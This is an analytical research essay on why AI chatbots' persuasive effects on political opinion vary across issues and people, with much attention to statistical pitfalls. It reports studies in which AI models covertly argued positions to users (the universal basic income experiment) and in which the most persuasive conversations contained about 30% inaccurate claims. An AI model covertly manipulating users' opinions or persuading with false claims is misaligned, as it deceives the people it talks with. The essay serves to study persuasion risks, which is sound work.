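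Coppock acknowledges that the opinions of different groups sometimes diverge in the real world. Support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2019 in all 25 demographic groups that the Pew Research Center tracked. On abortion, however, Democrats and Republicans held almost identical average views in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved apart. He suggests that the abortion debate may have contained more polarizing group cues. The two parties may also have heard different arguments, and some people may have changed party to match their views.

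An experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how differences in exposure alone might make some people's attitudes move more than others'. Participants used an AI assistant that covertly argued for or against universal basic income, and the assistant found more natural openings to argue for it. Participants whose assistant argued for the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for the others. Opponents of the policy moved by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022. In the single open conversation, where everyone in the persuasion group discussed the policy, supporters moved more than opponents, by 0.42 compared with 0.22. Velez and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the data, so they are only suggestive, but they fit Coppock's point that differences in what people hear can look like differences in how they respond.

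### What the view predicts for AI

If this view is right, strong partisans should still move when a chatbot argues against their side, and the mix of strong and weak attitudes on an issue should change the average effect only a little. Suppose people with weak attitudes move 10 points and people with strong ones move 8. The average effect would be 9.6 points on an issue where 80% of participants hold weak attitudes and 8.4 points on an issue where only 20% do, a gap of 1.2 points. If the two groups moved 12 and 4 points instead, the gap would be 4.8 points.

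The evidence from AI so far better supports the claim that persuasion moves most people in similar directions than the claim that it moves them by similar amounts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found similar effects when it looked only at participants who had opposed the position argued. But supporters of universal basic income moved nearly twice as far as opponents in the open conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found larger effects among people who initially disagreed.

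*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) directly tested whether people move to a similar degree when a model argues for or against their own party's side. The researchers expected that they would, but the results did not support this. None of five other characteristics that the researchers thought might affect receptiveness had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The second result is closer to what Coppock would expect, although the analysis covered only 1,523 people and could have missed moderate differences.

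The gap between the Harris–Trump experiment and the one on psychedelic drugs is harder to explain on Coppock's view. The gap is too large to call modest, and if people with strong and weak attitudes respond alike, it can't have arisen because more voters had made up their minds about the candidates. Coppock's view is still compatible with the other explanation, that the chatbot had little new to tell voters about the candidates.

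## The view that what people have already heard decides the effect

A third explanation for the differences between issues is that persuasion works by giving people relevant information they lack. On this view, a chatbot can tell people much more that they don't already know about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs than about a presidential race. If the chatbot had little new to tell voters about Harris and Trump, its small effect may have had nothing to do with how firmly they held their views.

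This explanation fits some campaign results that are hard to explain with the other two. Canvassing in Ohio stopped working in the final weeks of 2016, by which time voters there had heard much more of the campaign than they had in August. Independents had presumably seen the same advertisements as partisans, so on this view there was no reason for them to be easier to persuade. Letters worked in Oregon in 2008, unless that result was a fluke, and they gave pro-choice voters a new fact about a candidate whose party they already knew.

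### How earlier exposure hides an effect

Pretreatment is exposure to relevant arguments before an experiment begins. Experimenters use a control group to learn what people would think without the message, but they can't learn this from people who have already heard it on the news.

Suppose an argument raises a person's support from 50 to 60 the first time they hear it and has no effect after that. If 80% of participants have already heard it, the control group will average 58 and the persuasion group 60. The experimenter will report an effect of 2 points, even though the argument moved each person by 10 when they first heard it. If all the participants had already heard it, the reported effect would be zero. The more people a message has already persuaded, the smaller its measured effect will be.

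Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, pointed out that experimenters had paid very little attention to what participants had already heard. They ran two studies, one that controlled participants' earlier exposure and one where it had happened naturally. Both showed that earlier exposure can change the result of a later experiment. They concluded that researchers who account for it can judge more accurately how easily public opinion moves. They also suggested that some citizens may be dogmatic and others more malleable, so commitment could matter as well.

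An AI experiment on an obscure issue therefore measures the effect of hearing arguments for the first time, while one run late in a high-profile campaign measures only the added effect of hearing arguments again.

Research on news coverage also supports this view. *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* compared a survey experiment with real reporting on Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. People outside the survey learned roughly as much as its participants only if their chosen news source carried the facts or they had been unsure of the facts from the start. The study measured learning, though, and people can learn a fact without changing their opinion of a policy.

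### Weighing a message against what a person already knows

Bayes' rule, which Coppock applied to whether a claim is true or false, also has a version for opinions on a scale. It gives each opinion a precision, meaning how much information stands behind it. If a person's prior opinion has precision p and a message has precision m, then:

shift in opinion = m ÷ (p + m) × (position the message points to − prior opinion)

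If someone starts at 20 and hears a message that points to 80, with m = 1, the distance is 60 points. A person who knows little about the issue (p = 1) moves half of that distance, or 30 points, while one who knows a lot (p = 9) moves a tenth of it, or 6 points. The next table adds a mild supporter, who starts at 60, only 20 points from the message's position.

| | Opponent, starting at 20 | Supporter, starting at 60 |
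|---|---|---|
| Knows little (p = 1) | 30 | 10 |
| Knows a lot (p = 9) | 6 | 2 |

The formula therefore predicts that opponents move more than equally well-informed supporters, and that well-informed people move less than less informed people with the same initial attitude. The first prediction fits the larger effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who initially disagreed, and the minimum wage experiment, in which opponents moved most. Because m ÷ (p + m) always lies between 0 and 1, the formula also predicts that nobody moves away from the message, which fits the many studies that have failed to find backlash.

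Repeated exposure raises precision too. Suppose the poorly informed opponent hears three messages, each with new evidence that points to 80. The first moves them from 20 to 50, the second to 60 and the third to 65. A researcher who measured only the third message's effect would find a shift of 5 points, although the three messages together produced a shift of 45. If the later messages only repeated the first one's evidence, they should have no effect.

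In an election, the evidence usually comes from both sides. Opposing messages can cancel out and leave a voter's opinion unchanged, while the precision of that opinion keeps rising. Such a voter might answer 40 in both January and October but be much harder to move in October. The opinion participants give before the conversation doesn't show this difference, so researchers would have to measure what people know or have heard.

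Nobody observes p or m directly, so the formula can too easily be made to fit results that seem to contradict it. In Coppock's flat tax experiment, Democrats presumably started further from Senator Paul's position than Republicans did, yet on Mechanical Turk they moved only about half as far. A Bayesian can reply that Democrats gave a Republican senator's article less weight, so m was lower for them. That may well be true, but it uses party to explain a result that the formula only describes.

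Precision can also come from something other than information. A woman who has read widely about gun control and a man whose family has always owned guns may be equally certain of their views, in which case they would have the same p in the formula. The information view is a claim about where their certainty comes from, so it can't be tested with the formula alone.

### The number of facts a chatbot offers

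The largest body of evidence on information in AI persuasion comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who randomly assigned chatbots to different persuasion strategies. Chatbots told to present plenty of facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for those told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. Its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Strategies that led chatbots to make more claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 pp more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. At 0.30 pp per claim, a difference of 15 claims would correspond to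 4.5 pp. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between experimental conditions, which combined different models, prompts and training methods. Among models trained by AI companies, it explained 75%.

Moral reframing ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the listener's views at length. Both seem well suited to people who would otherwise defend their position, but both did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. If commitment to a position were the main obstacle, these methods should have worked better, unless the chatbots used them badly.

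The link between claims and persuasion is less certain than the narrow range around the 0.30 figure (0.23 to 0.38) suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the strategies but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a chatbot's tone or the quality of its reasoning. Across strategies, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Claims also seem to explain only part of the effect. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which at 0.30 pp each would account for 1.7 points of the 9.4-point average effect. The first few claims may have a larger effect than later ones, as the Bayesian formula predicts, but it would have to be several times larger to account for most of the total.

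The researchers didn't record whether participants had already heard the claims they counted, so a well-known statistic counted the same as an unfamiliar one. This is the main limitation in using the results to explain why issues differ. The 44% figure is also about why some chatbots and prompts persuaded more than others, and it could be just as high if people's earlier exposure made no difference.

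Other experiments have not found that an information prompt reliably helps. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same prompt and found no overall gain, because it made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less so. Conversations that cited more evidence and numbers did not change opinions more either. The issues were the federal minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, and Americans may already have heard much of the evidence on both. That could explain why facts added little on average, but not why the same prompt had opposite effects on different companies' models.

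### Chatbots told to avoid facts

A more direct approach is to prevent the chatbot from using facts. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, during the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants). Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and the researchers randomly assigned whether it could use facts.

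The effect here is the gap in candidate preference, on a 0-to-100 scale, between people whose chatbots argued for opposite candidates. Telling the chatbots to avoid facts cut the gap by 5.9 points in Canada, from 10.0 to about 4.2, and by 7.7 points in Poland, from 9.9 to 2.2. The next table gives the average movement towards the candidate each chatbot supported, from before the conversation to after it.

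| Candidate the chatbot supported | Usual instructions | No facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.55 | 2.01 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.15 | 2.51 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.24 | 1.90 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.17 | 0.40 |

Without facts, the chatbot that argued for Nawrocki had no detectable effect overall, and his own supporters moved about 3 points towards his opponent. A vague case for a candidate may be worse than none if it leaves supporters wondering whether a better case exists. Lin and colleagues also tested a chatbot in Poland that kept its facts but could not adapt its arguments to the participant. This reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

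The effect was sizeable with facts and small without them, even though these were national contests between well-known parties, where voters should have been hard to persuade. If party loyalty prevented people from taking in evidence, removing the evidence should have changed little. The smaller effect in the American race would also fit the information view if American voters had already heard more about their candidates than Canadians and Poles had about theirs.

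However, besides removing facts, the instructions prohibited "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and any other persuasion based on reasons, and told the chatbot to keep its case general. The resulting conversations contained less evidence and fewer answers to likely objections. A persuader who is not allowed to give reasons is at a disadvantage even with an audience that knows all the facts. Chen and colleagues add that such a restriction may make a model perform worse in general.

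When chatbots avoided facts, the effect fell by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. In the British experiments, 5.6 claims at 0.30 percentage points each would account for only about 18% of the effect. Differences between the countries or the outcomes could explain some of that gap, and the loss of reasoned argument could too. A cleaner test would let both chatbots argue as well as they could but give only one of them facts that participants had not heard.

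The effect on voting intentions was also less clear. Avoiding facts significantly reduced the effect on intentions to vote for Poilievre, but not for Carney or either Polish candidate in the first round. The estimates for those three were in the same direction but imprecise.

### Separating information from commitment

People who care about an issue tend to read about it, so prior information and attitude strength usually go together. A finding that politically knowledgeable people move less is therefore compatible with both explanations. So is a finding that famous issues produce small effects, since fame brings both strong feelings and familiar arguments. The explanations only come apart for people who have one without the other:

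| Participant | If information decides | If commitment decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cares little, argument is new | Large shift | Large shift |
| Cares a lot, argument is familiar | Small shift | Small shift |
| Cares a lot, argument is new | Large shift | Small shift |
| Cares little, argument is familiar | Small shift | Large shift |

Most experiments on obscure issues fall in the first row and most experiments on famous contests fall in the second, so comparing them does little to show which explanation is right. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to measure how far committed people move when they hear a relevant argument for the first time. Oregon's pro-choice voters come close to this case.

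Researchers can also change what people know without changing how committed they are. *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* describes an experiment on gun control with 1,011 participants. Randomly chosen participants received a large set of credible facts on both sides and a modest incentive to learn them. They were willing to learn facts that went against their views, and the added knowledge made attitudes less polarized. Taber and Lodge had seen the most knowledgeable students move further apart after reading both sides, but those students differed from the others in more than knowledge, a problem that random assignment removes. The experiment shows that information can move people on a bitterly partisan issue, though the most committed may still have moved less than the rest.

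One result from a real campaign fits the information view less well. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) tested whether a fact-check reduced belief in an incorrect campaign claim during Britain's 2017 general election. The fact-check reduced belief in the short term, across political divisions and regardless of prior exposure. If earlier exposure decided the effect, people who had heard more should have responded less. But people may have heard the claim many times without hearing the correction, so the fact-check may have been new to all of them. The result fits even less well with the idea that partisans reject unwelcome information.

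Researchers could fill all four rows of the table with an AI experiment in which they supply the earlier exposure. They would measure how much participants cared about an issue, then give a random half of them a set of arguments without naming any party. A week later, a chatbot would use either those arguments or equally good new ones, again at random. If familiar arguments had little effect and new ones moved committed and uncommitted people equally far, the result would support the information view. If committed people moved less even when the arguments were new to them, what they had already heard could not fully explain the difference.

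## When a measured difference between issues is real

The three views give different reasons why people might be easier to persuade on one issue than on another. But an experiment can also find different effects on two issues when people are equally persuadable on both. The difference can come from the starting level of support, the way researchers code the answers, or the comparison group they use. It can also come from chance, especially when a study spreads its participants over hundreds of issues.

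### Room to move

A ceiling effect is a limit on measured change that occurs when people are already near the end of the scale. If support for a policy averages 85 out of 100, a chatbot that argues for it can raise the average by at most 15 points, while one that argues against it can lower it by up to 85.

Suppose that people on every issue move a fifth of the way towards the end of the scale that the chatbot favours:

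| Average support beforehand | Chatbot argues for the policy | Chatbot argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +10 | −10 |
| 85 | +3 | −17 |

If a researcher's chatbot argued for both policies, the effects would be 3 points for the popular policy and 10 for the other, and the researcher might conclude that people hold their views on the popular policy more firmly. If the chatbot argued against both, the effects would be 17 and 10 points, and views on the popular policy would seem easier to change.

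Choosing issues with the same average support doesn't fully solve this. Suppose everyone moves 10 points towards the policy, or as far as they can before reaching the scale's maximum of 100. If everyone starts at 85, the average rises by 10 points. If half start at 70 and half at 100, the average is still 85, but only the people at 70 can move, so the average rises by 5.

In the first of two experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots argued against a $15 minimum wage and in favour of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Support beforehand averaged 4.15 for the minimum wage and 2.83 for the tuition policy on a five-point scale, or 79 and 46 on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbots therefore had plenty of room to shift the average on both issues. If they had argued for the minimum wage, they could have raised its average by no more than 0.85 points. The minimum wage result applies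 only to arguments against the policy.

Hackenburg and colleagues chose the first ten of their 707 issues partly for moderate initial support, to avoid this problem. Researchers can also try to correct for it afterwards by dividing each effect by the available room, which gives one fifth for both policies in the table. But the correction works only because the example assumes that people move a fixed share of the distance. If they move a fixed 10 points instead, the correction makes two equal effects look unequal, at one fifth of the available room on one issue and two thirds on the other.

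### Yes-or-no answers

Researchers often convert answers on a scale into the percentage of people who support a policy, which is easier to understand. This conversion can create a measured difference between two issues even when opinions shift equally on both.

If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone above a cutoff counts as a supporter, a conversation that moves every person by 0.2 standard deviations will carry some of them across the cutoff. How many cross depends on how many were already close to it, and that number is largest when support is near 50%.

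| Support beforehand | Gain when opinion moves up by 0.2 standard deviations | Loss when it moves down by the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.9 pp | 7.9 pp |
| 70% | 6.6 pp | 7.3 pp |
| 90% | 3.1 pp | 4.0 pp |

The same change of opinion raises the share of people above the cutoff by about 8 percentage points on an evenly divided issue and about 3 on a popular one. The increase is smaller on the popular issue because most people were already well above the cutoff, so moving them further didn't change the count. This isn't a ceiling effect in the ordinary sense, since everyone in this example still had room to move up the scale.

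In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the gap between issues depended on how they coded the answers. When they coded them as yes or no, the average effect was 20.3 percentage points on immigration and 13.6 on the minimum wage. The immigration effect was about 50% larger, and the gap was nearly six times its standard error. On the original five-point scale, the effects were 0.57 and 0.52 points. That gap was about a tenth of the smaller effect and less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

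In their second experiment, which issue showed the larger effect depended on the coding. With a plain instruction to persuade, the chatbots moved 18.4% of participants across the cutoff on immigration and 13.7% on the minimum wage. On the five-point scale, the effect was slightly larger for the minimum wage (0.57 points) than for immigration (0.53 points). The order of the issues also reversed with the prompt that told chatbots to use information.

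Within the minimum wage issue, the side that moved more also depended on the measure. Chatbots in the second experiment argued against whatever view the participant held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved supporters of the higher wage by 0.70 points on the five-point scale and opponents by 0.41. But with yes-or-no coding, it moved 16.2% of supporters and 20.1% of opponents. The other three models showed the same reversal. Many supporters presumably started at "strongly agree", from which they could move a whole point and still count as supporters.

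Both codings are valid, because someone forecasting a referendum needs to know how many people change sides, while someone studying how firmly people hold opinions needs to know how far they move. But a claim that people are easier to persuade on one issue than on another should also hold on the full scale, unless the claim is only about votes.

### One-sided and two-sided comparisons

Suppose support for a policy starts at 50. A chatbot that argues for the policy raises support to 55, one that argues against it lowers support to 45, and support in a neutral control group stays at 50. A one-sided contrast compares one of the persuasive chatbots with the control group and gives an effect of 5 points. A two-sided contrast compares the two persuasive chatbots with each other and gives 10 points, because it adds the two shifts together. A reader who compares this with a one-sided effect of 5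 points on another issue will wrongly think that opinion on the first issue is twice as easy to change.

The 10.0-point gap that Lin and colleagues found in Canada is a two-sided contrast, while the 9.4-point average that Hackenburg and colleagues found across British policies is one-sided. Average movement towards each Canadian candidate was only about 5 points, so the similarity between the two figures does not show that a national election is as easy to influence as an ordinary policy question. The 5-point figure is also the one to compare with the 2 to 3 points by which chatbots raised support for Harris or Trump. The Canadian effect is then roughly twice the American one, rather than four times as large.

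Halving a two-sided contrast gives the effect of each side only if both sides moved opinion by the same amount. In the earlier example with 85% average support, the two sides moved opinion by 3 and 17 points, so halving the total gives 10 points, which is wrong for both.

Two-sided contrasts do have one advantage. If people move a share *s* of the distance to the end of the scale and support starts at *x*, then:

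two-sided contrast = *s* × (100 − *x*) + *s* × *x* = 100 × *s*

The starting level of support cancels out of the contrast between the two persuasive chatbots. With *s* at one fifth, that contrast is 20 points whether support starts at 50 or at 85, so two equally persuadable issues produce equal results. This holds only if attitudes move proportionally, but it makes the two-sided design less sensitive to which side is popular. An experiment that also includes a neutral control group can report all three comparisons: each chatbot against the control, and the two chatbots against each other.

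Studies can also differ in what they call a control group. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether people resist a chatbot more when they know what it is doing. All 1,500 British participants talked with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. Some first saw a label saying that it was an AI, some also saw its instructions to change their opinion, and the control group saw neither. Support in the control group rose by 12.6 points from before the conversation to after it. Because this group also talked with the persuasive chatbot, that figure is not a difference from people who had a neutral conversation. The figures 12.6 and 9.4 alone therefore do not show that these 60 policies were easier to change opinions on than the earlier British ones.

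### Drift away from extreme answers

A change from before to after is particularly misleading when researchers group people by their first answer. Among people who answer 90, more will have put the slider too high than too low, so if they answer again their average will be closer to everyone else's. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If answers are equally spread out on both occasions and correlate at *r*, the expected second answer without any persuasion is:

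expected second answer = average + *r* × (first answer − average)

Suppose that the average is 50, *r* is 0.8 and a persuasive conversation adds 5 points to everyone's opinion.

| First answer | Second answer, control group | Second answer, after persuasion | Change from before to after | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 23 | +13 | 5 |
| 90 | 82 | 87 | −3 | 5 |

The conversation affected opponents and supporters equally when each group is compared with control participants who gave the same first answer. Looking only at changes from before to after would wrongly suggest that opponents are very easy to persuade and that supporters moved away from the position of a chatbot that agreed with them.

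The same drift can create an apparent difference between issues. Suppose two people both answer 20, one about a policy with average support of 30 and the other about a policy with average support of 70. With *r* at 0.8 and no persuasion, their expected second answers are 22 and 30. A study that selected opponents and reported only their changes would find a shift of 2 points on the unpopular policy and 10 on the popular one. Opponents of the popular policy would seem to hold their opinion more weakly, but the two groups differ only in how far their first answers were from the average.

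In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the relation between first and second answers in the group without a disclosure was:

opinion afterwards = 27.7 + 0.70 × opinion beforehand

On average, people who started at 20 finished about 22 points higher, those who started at 85 finished about 2 points higher, and those who started above 92 finished slightly lower. Opponents may truly have moved further, supporters had less room to move, and some of the pattern is probably drift. No analysis can separate these explanations without participants who had no persuasive conversation. The 15.2-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who initially disagreed is firmer evidence because it comes from a comparison with a control group. Drift can't explain that effect, although more room to move still could.

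Selection by earlier results creates the same problem for whole issues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which the 707-issue study had measured large effects, between 10.1 and 21.3 points. They were testing whether a warning weakens persuasion, so they needed issues on which persuasion occurs. But issues with the highest measured effects tend to be those where chance raised the estimate. In a new study, the measured effects should be smaller on average and closer together, even if nothing about the issues has changed.

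### How much of the spread is noise

An estimate for one issue depends on which people happened to discuss it. Estimates for different issues will therefore differ even if every issue has the same true effect. If the errors are independent of the true effects, the variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

observed variance between issues = true variance between issues + sampling variance

In a study with many issues, the sampling variance of each issue's estimate can be very large. Two of the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues collected 47,417 responses on 697 issues, or about 68 per issue. If one participant in twenty is in the control group, an issue has a little over 60 people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and three or four who didn't. Such small samples make the data poorly suited to ranking issues, though not to comparing models and methods of persuasion across all issues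 together, which is what the researchers used it for.

Take an issue with 60 treated participants, whose opinions change with a standard deviation of 16 points, and 4 control participants, whose opinions change with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the estimated effect is:

√(16² ÷ 60 + 10² ÷ 4) = √(4.3 + 25) ≈ 5.4 pp

The four control participants contribute 85% of the sampling variance. If one of them misreads the question and their answer moves 40 points, the estimate for the whole issue changes by 10 points.

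If 700 issues all had a true effect of exactly 9 points, and each estimate had a standard error of 5.4, the highest estimate would be about 26 and the lowest about −8. About 33 issues would have negative estimates, and an analyst could easily write a plausible explanation for each one. To be reasonably confident that two particular issues differ, the analyst would need a gap of about 15 points between their estimates. The average over all 700 issues would still be precise, with a standard error of about 0.2.

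If the estimates for different issues have a standard deviation of 6 points, their observed variance is 36. Sampling error accounts for 29.3 of that, or more than four fifths. The remaining 6.7 is the true variance between issues, which gives a true standard deviation of about 2.6 points.

Even this corrected figure depends heavily on the standard deviation of the control participants' changes. If that were 8 rather than 10, the same calculation would give a true standard deviation of 4.0. If it were 12, the sampling variance would exceed the observed variance, leaving none to attribute to true differences between issues. Measuring how much issues differ therefore requires a good estimate of how much control participants' answers vary, and four people are too few to provide one.

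Splitting the same 64 participants equally would reduce the standard error from 5.4 to 3.3 points. Combining the control participants from all issues could also reduce it, to about 2.1 points, if answers drift by the same amount on every issue. That assumption is risky when issues start at different levels of support, for the reasons given above.

Whether an effect appears to differ between issues can depend on how the issues are grouped. *Just the Facts* (2026), which examines how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, tested whether the effect differed by topic. With 12 topic groups, some with as few as two control participants, the P value was 0.016, which researchers would normally call significant. With nine groups, it was 0.809, which is no evidence of a difference. The tiny control groups probably explain why the results differed.

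### Partial pooling

The same two variances can improve the estimate for each issue. Partial pooling pulls every estimate towards the average of all issues, and pulls noisy estimates the furthest:

weight = true variance ÷ (true variance + sampling variance)

pooled estimate = average + weight × (issue's own estimate − average)

In the example, the weight is 6.7 ÷ 36, or about 0.19. Suppose the average effect is 9 points and one issue has an estimate of 30. That issue's pooled estimate is 9 + 0.19 × 21, or about 13 points. People are probably easier to persuade on this issue than on the average one, but not three times as easy. An issue with an estimate of −8, which looks like backlash, has a pooled estimate of about +6. With ten times as many participants on each issue, the weight would rise to 0.70, and the estimate of 30 would fall only to about 24.

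Partial pooling works best when the true effects across issues roughly follow a single bell curve. If one issue is exceptional, the method will pull its estimate too far towards the others. Researchers can reduce this risk by pulling each estimate towards the average for similar issues, such as other partisan ones. *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs* (Clifford and Rainey, 2023) describes a statistical model for experiments that cover many topics. The model estimates the typical effect, the standard deviation of true effects across topics and the effect for each topic, and it can relate those effects to features of the topics. Clifford and Rainey tested it on a very large study of ways to strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes and found it worked well.

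Many analyses include a random intercept for issue, which lets opinion be higher on some issues than on others. In an experiment with a control group, this accounts for different levels of support but assumes that the conversation has the same effect on every issue. To estimate how much effects vary, the model must also let the gap between treated and control participants differ by issue. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used random intercepts, which was reasonable because its aim was to estimate average effects. As a robustness check, it also repeated the analysis with one issue left out at a time. This can show whether a single issue produces the average result, but it doesn't measure how much the effect varies between issues.

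Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used partial pooling on people rather than issues, to find out whether any individual human had been more persuasive than AI. After pooling, the highest of the 318 human estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Without pooling, three of the 318 were significantly higher than AI's, but about 16 would have been by chance if every human had been exactly as persuasive as AI. A search through hundreds of issues for unusual ones needs the same calculation.

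Pooled estimates can also look more consistent than the evidence behind them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that telling people about the chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points on average, and the pooled estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies. But each policy had only about eight people in each group, which implies a standard error of roughly 9.5 points for a single policy. Even if the true reduction had been 6.8 points on every policy, about 14 of the 60 unpooled estimates would have shown an increase. The pooled estimates all agree largely because pooling drew them towards a clearly negative average. They are compatible with a similar effect on every policy but are weak evidence for it.

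An estimated variance of zero needs the same caution. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated that elite debaters differed from one another in persuasiveness by exactly zero. They substituted 0.7 points, the figure for all the human groups together, rather than conclude that all 56 debaters were equally persuasive. Small samples often produce an estimate of zero because the noise is large enough to explain all the observed variation, but true differences may still exist.

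### The search for a true figure

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much the true effect of AI persuasion, compared with having no persuasive conversation, varies across a broad set of issues. Two published analyses come close.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated how much average opinion after the conversation varied between their 60 policies, adjusting for people's first answers and what they had learned about the chatbot. The standard deviation between policies was 2.6 points. Everyone in the study talked to the persuasive chatbot, so this is a rough measure of how much persuasion varied. With an average shift of 12.6 points, it implies that most policies had shifts between about 7 and 18 points. A difference of that size would matter to a campaign, though it is much smaller than the difference between the Harris–Trump and psychedelic drug experiments.

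The raw policy averages would have varied much more. After the same adjustments, opinions within a policy had a standard deviation of 19.4 points. Each policy had about 25 participants, so the sampling error of its average was about 3.9 points, and true differences with a standard deviation of 2.6 points would have appeared as one of about 4.7. Partial pooling would give each policy's own average a weight of 0.31.

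The figure of 2.6 could be too low, because the researchers selected policies with large earlier effects, which probably left out the most resistant ones and made the rest look more alike. It could also be too high, because their adjustment used a single line for all policies. If answers drift towards a different average on each policy, some of that drift will look like a difference in persuasion, as it did for the two people who both answered 20.

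Chen and colleagues estimated how much the effects varied across four combinations of issue and side. For the yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation was about 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. Four combinations are too few for a reliable estimate, and most of the variation was between sides rather than issues. On immigration, the models moved 19 to 31% of opponents towards support but only 5 to 9% of supporters towards opposition. Averaged over both sides, Claude's effects on the two issues were 19.3 and 16.7 points. Because participants' own views determined which side they heard, the gap between sides could be due to the arguments or to the people.

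Attempts to explain the variation between issues are also hard to judge without a good estimate of how much of it is real. Noise in the estimated effects weakens their correlation with any feature of the issues, multiplying it by the square root of the partial-pooling weight. With the weight of 0.19 from the earlier example, a correlation of 0.7 between an issue's salience and its true effect would appear as about 0.3. Salience would then seem to explain 9% of the differences between issues when it really explained about half.

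## Whether people with stronger attitudes move less

Comparing people who discussed the same issue avoids many of the problems of comparing different issues. However, most published comparisons sort participants by how much they disagreed with the chatbot rather than by how strongly they held their view.

### People who disagreed at the start

Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 percentage points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the policy. They also estimated how far the best available combination of model, instructions and training could move people. A statistical model predicted how persuasive each combination would be, without using the conversations it was making predictions about. They then measured the effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.

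| | Everyone | People who initially disagreed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average conversation | 9.4 | 15.2 | 1.6 |
| Most persuasive conversations | 15.9 | 26.1 | 1.6 |

An earlier draft by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the last effect as 26.5 rather than 26.1. Both versions describe it as 74.3% higher than 15.2, which works out to 26.5. The estimate must be less precise than the others, because only some of the 500 conversations were with people who disagreed.

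With a more persuasive AI, the effect grew by about 70% both among opponents and among everyone else. If opponents had been good at resisting, the increase should have been smaller among them. The most persuasive conversations contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, four times the usual number, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with the usual 16%. Opponents therefore seem to have responded to the large number of claims at least as much as other people did.

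Opponents may have moved more because they had more room to move, not because they held weaker attitudes. Suppose that 40% of participants start at an average of 25, the rest start at an average of 72, and everyone moves a fifth of the way towards 100. The opponents move 15 points, the others move 5.6, and the average movement overall is 9.4. These invented numbers almost match the published results, although everyone in the example is equally persuadable relative to the room they have. Other assumptions would fit too, so the example shows only that room to move could explain the whole difference.

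The 15.2-point figure also combines hundreds of issues. Unpopular policies have more opponents, so they count for more in the opponents' average. Part of the gap between opponents and everyone else could therefore come from differences in the issues they discussed.

### Strong opponents and supporters of legal psychedelics

The Massachusetts experiment by Lin and colleagues holds the issue fixed. Its 501 participants rated their support for Question 4, a ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelic substances, from 0 ("strongly no") to 100 ("strongly yes"). The researchers compared participants who had strong initial positions to a control group. Among everyone else, they compared a chatbot arguing for the measure with one arguing against it.

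| Initial position | Comparison | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | Chatbot for the measure, compared with control | 14.8 points higher |
| Strong supporters | Chatbot against the measure, compared with control | 5.6 points lower |
| Everyone else | Chatbot for the measure, compared with chatbot against it | 22.7 points higher |

The 22.7-point difference is a two-sided contrast. If both chatbots were equally effective, each moved people in the middle by about 11 points.

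Strong supporters of the measure moved less than people with less extreme views, but strong opponents seem to have moved more, which suggests that an extreme position does not in itself protect people from persuasion. Both groups had room to move, because each chatbot argued towards the opposite end of the scale from the person's own position. Perhaps the case for the measure contained more that its opponents had not heard, or perhaps its supporters cared more about the issue.

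The 9.2-point gap between the effects for the strong groups could also be due to chance. The 501 participants were split between three starting positions with two conditions each, or about 84 people per group if the groups were equal. If changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, each of those effects would have a standard error of about 3 points and the gap between them one of about 4.4, which would make the gap barely statistically significant.

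The news site PsyPost suggests that AI may be especially powerful in campaigns where voters' identities are less entrenched. This experiment can't test that idea, because it grouped people by their position on the measure, not by how entrenched they were. "Strong opponent" here means someone with an extreme opinion. If half of the strong opponents held firm views and moved 4.6 points, while the other half had barely thought about the measure and moved 25, the published average would still be 14.8, even though strength mattered a great deal.

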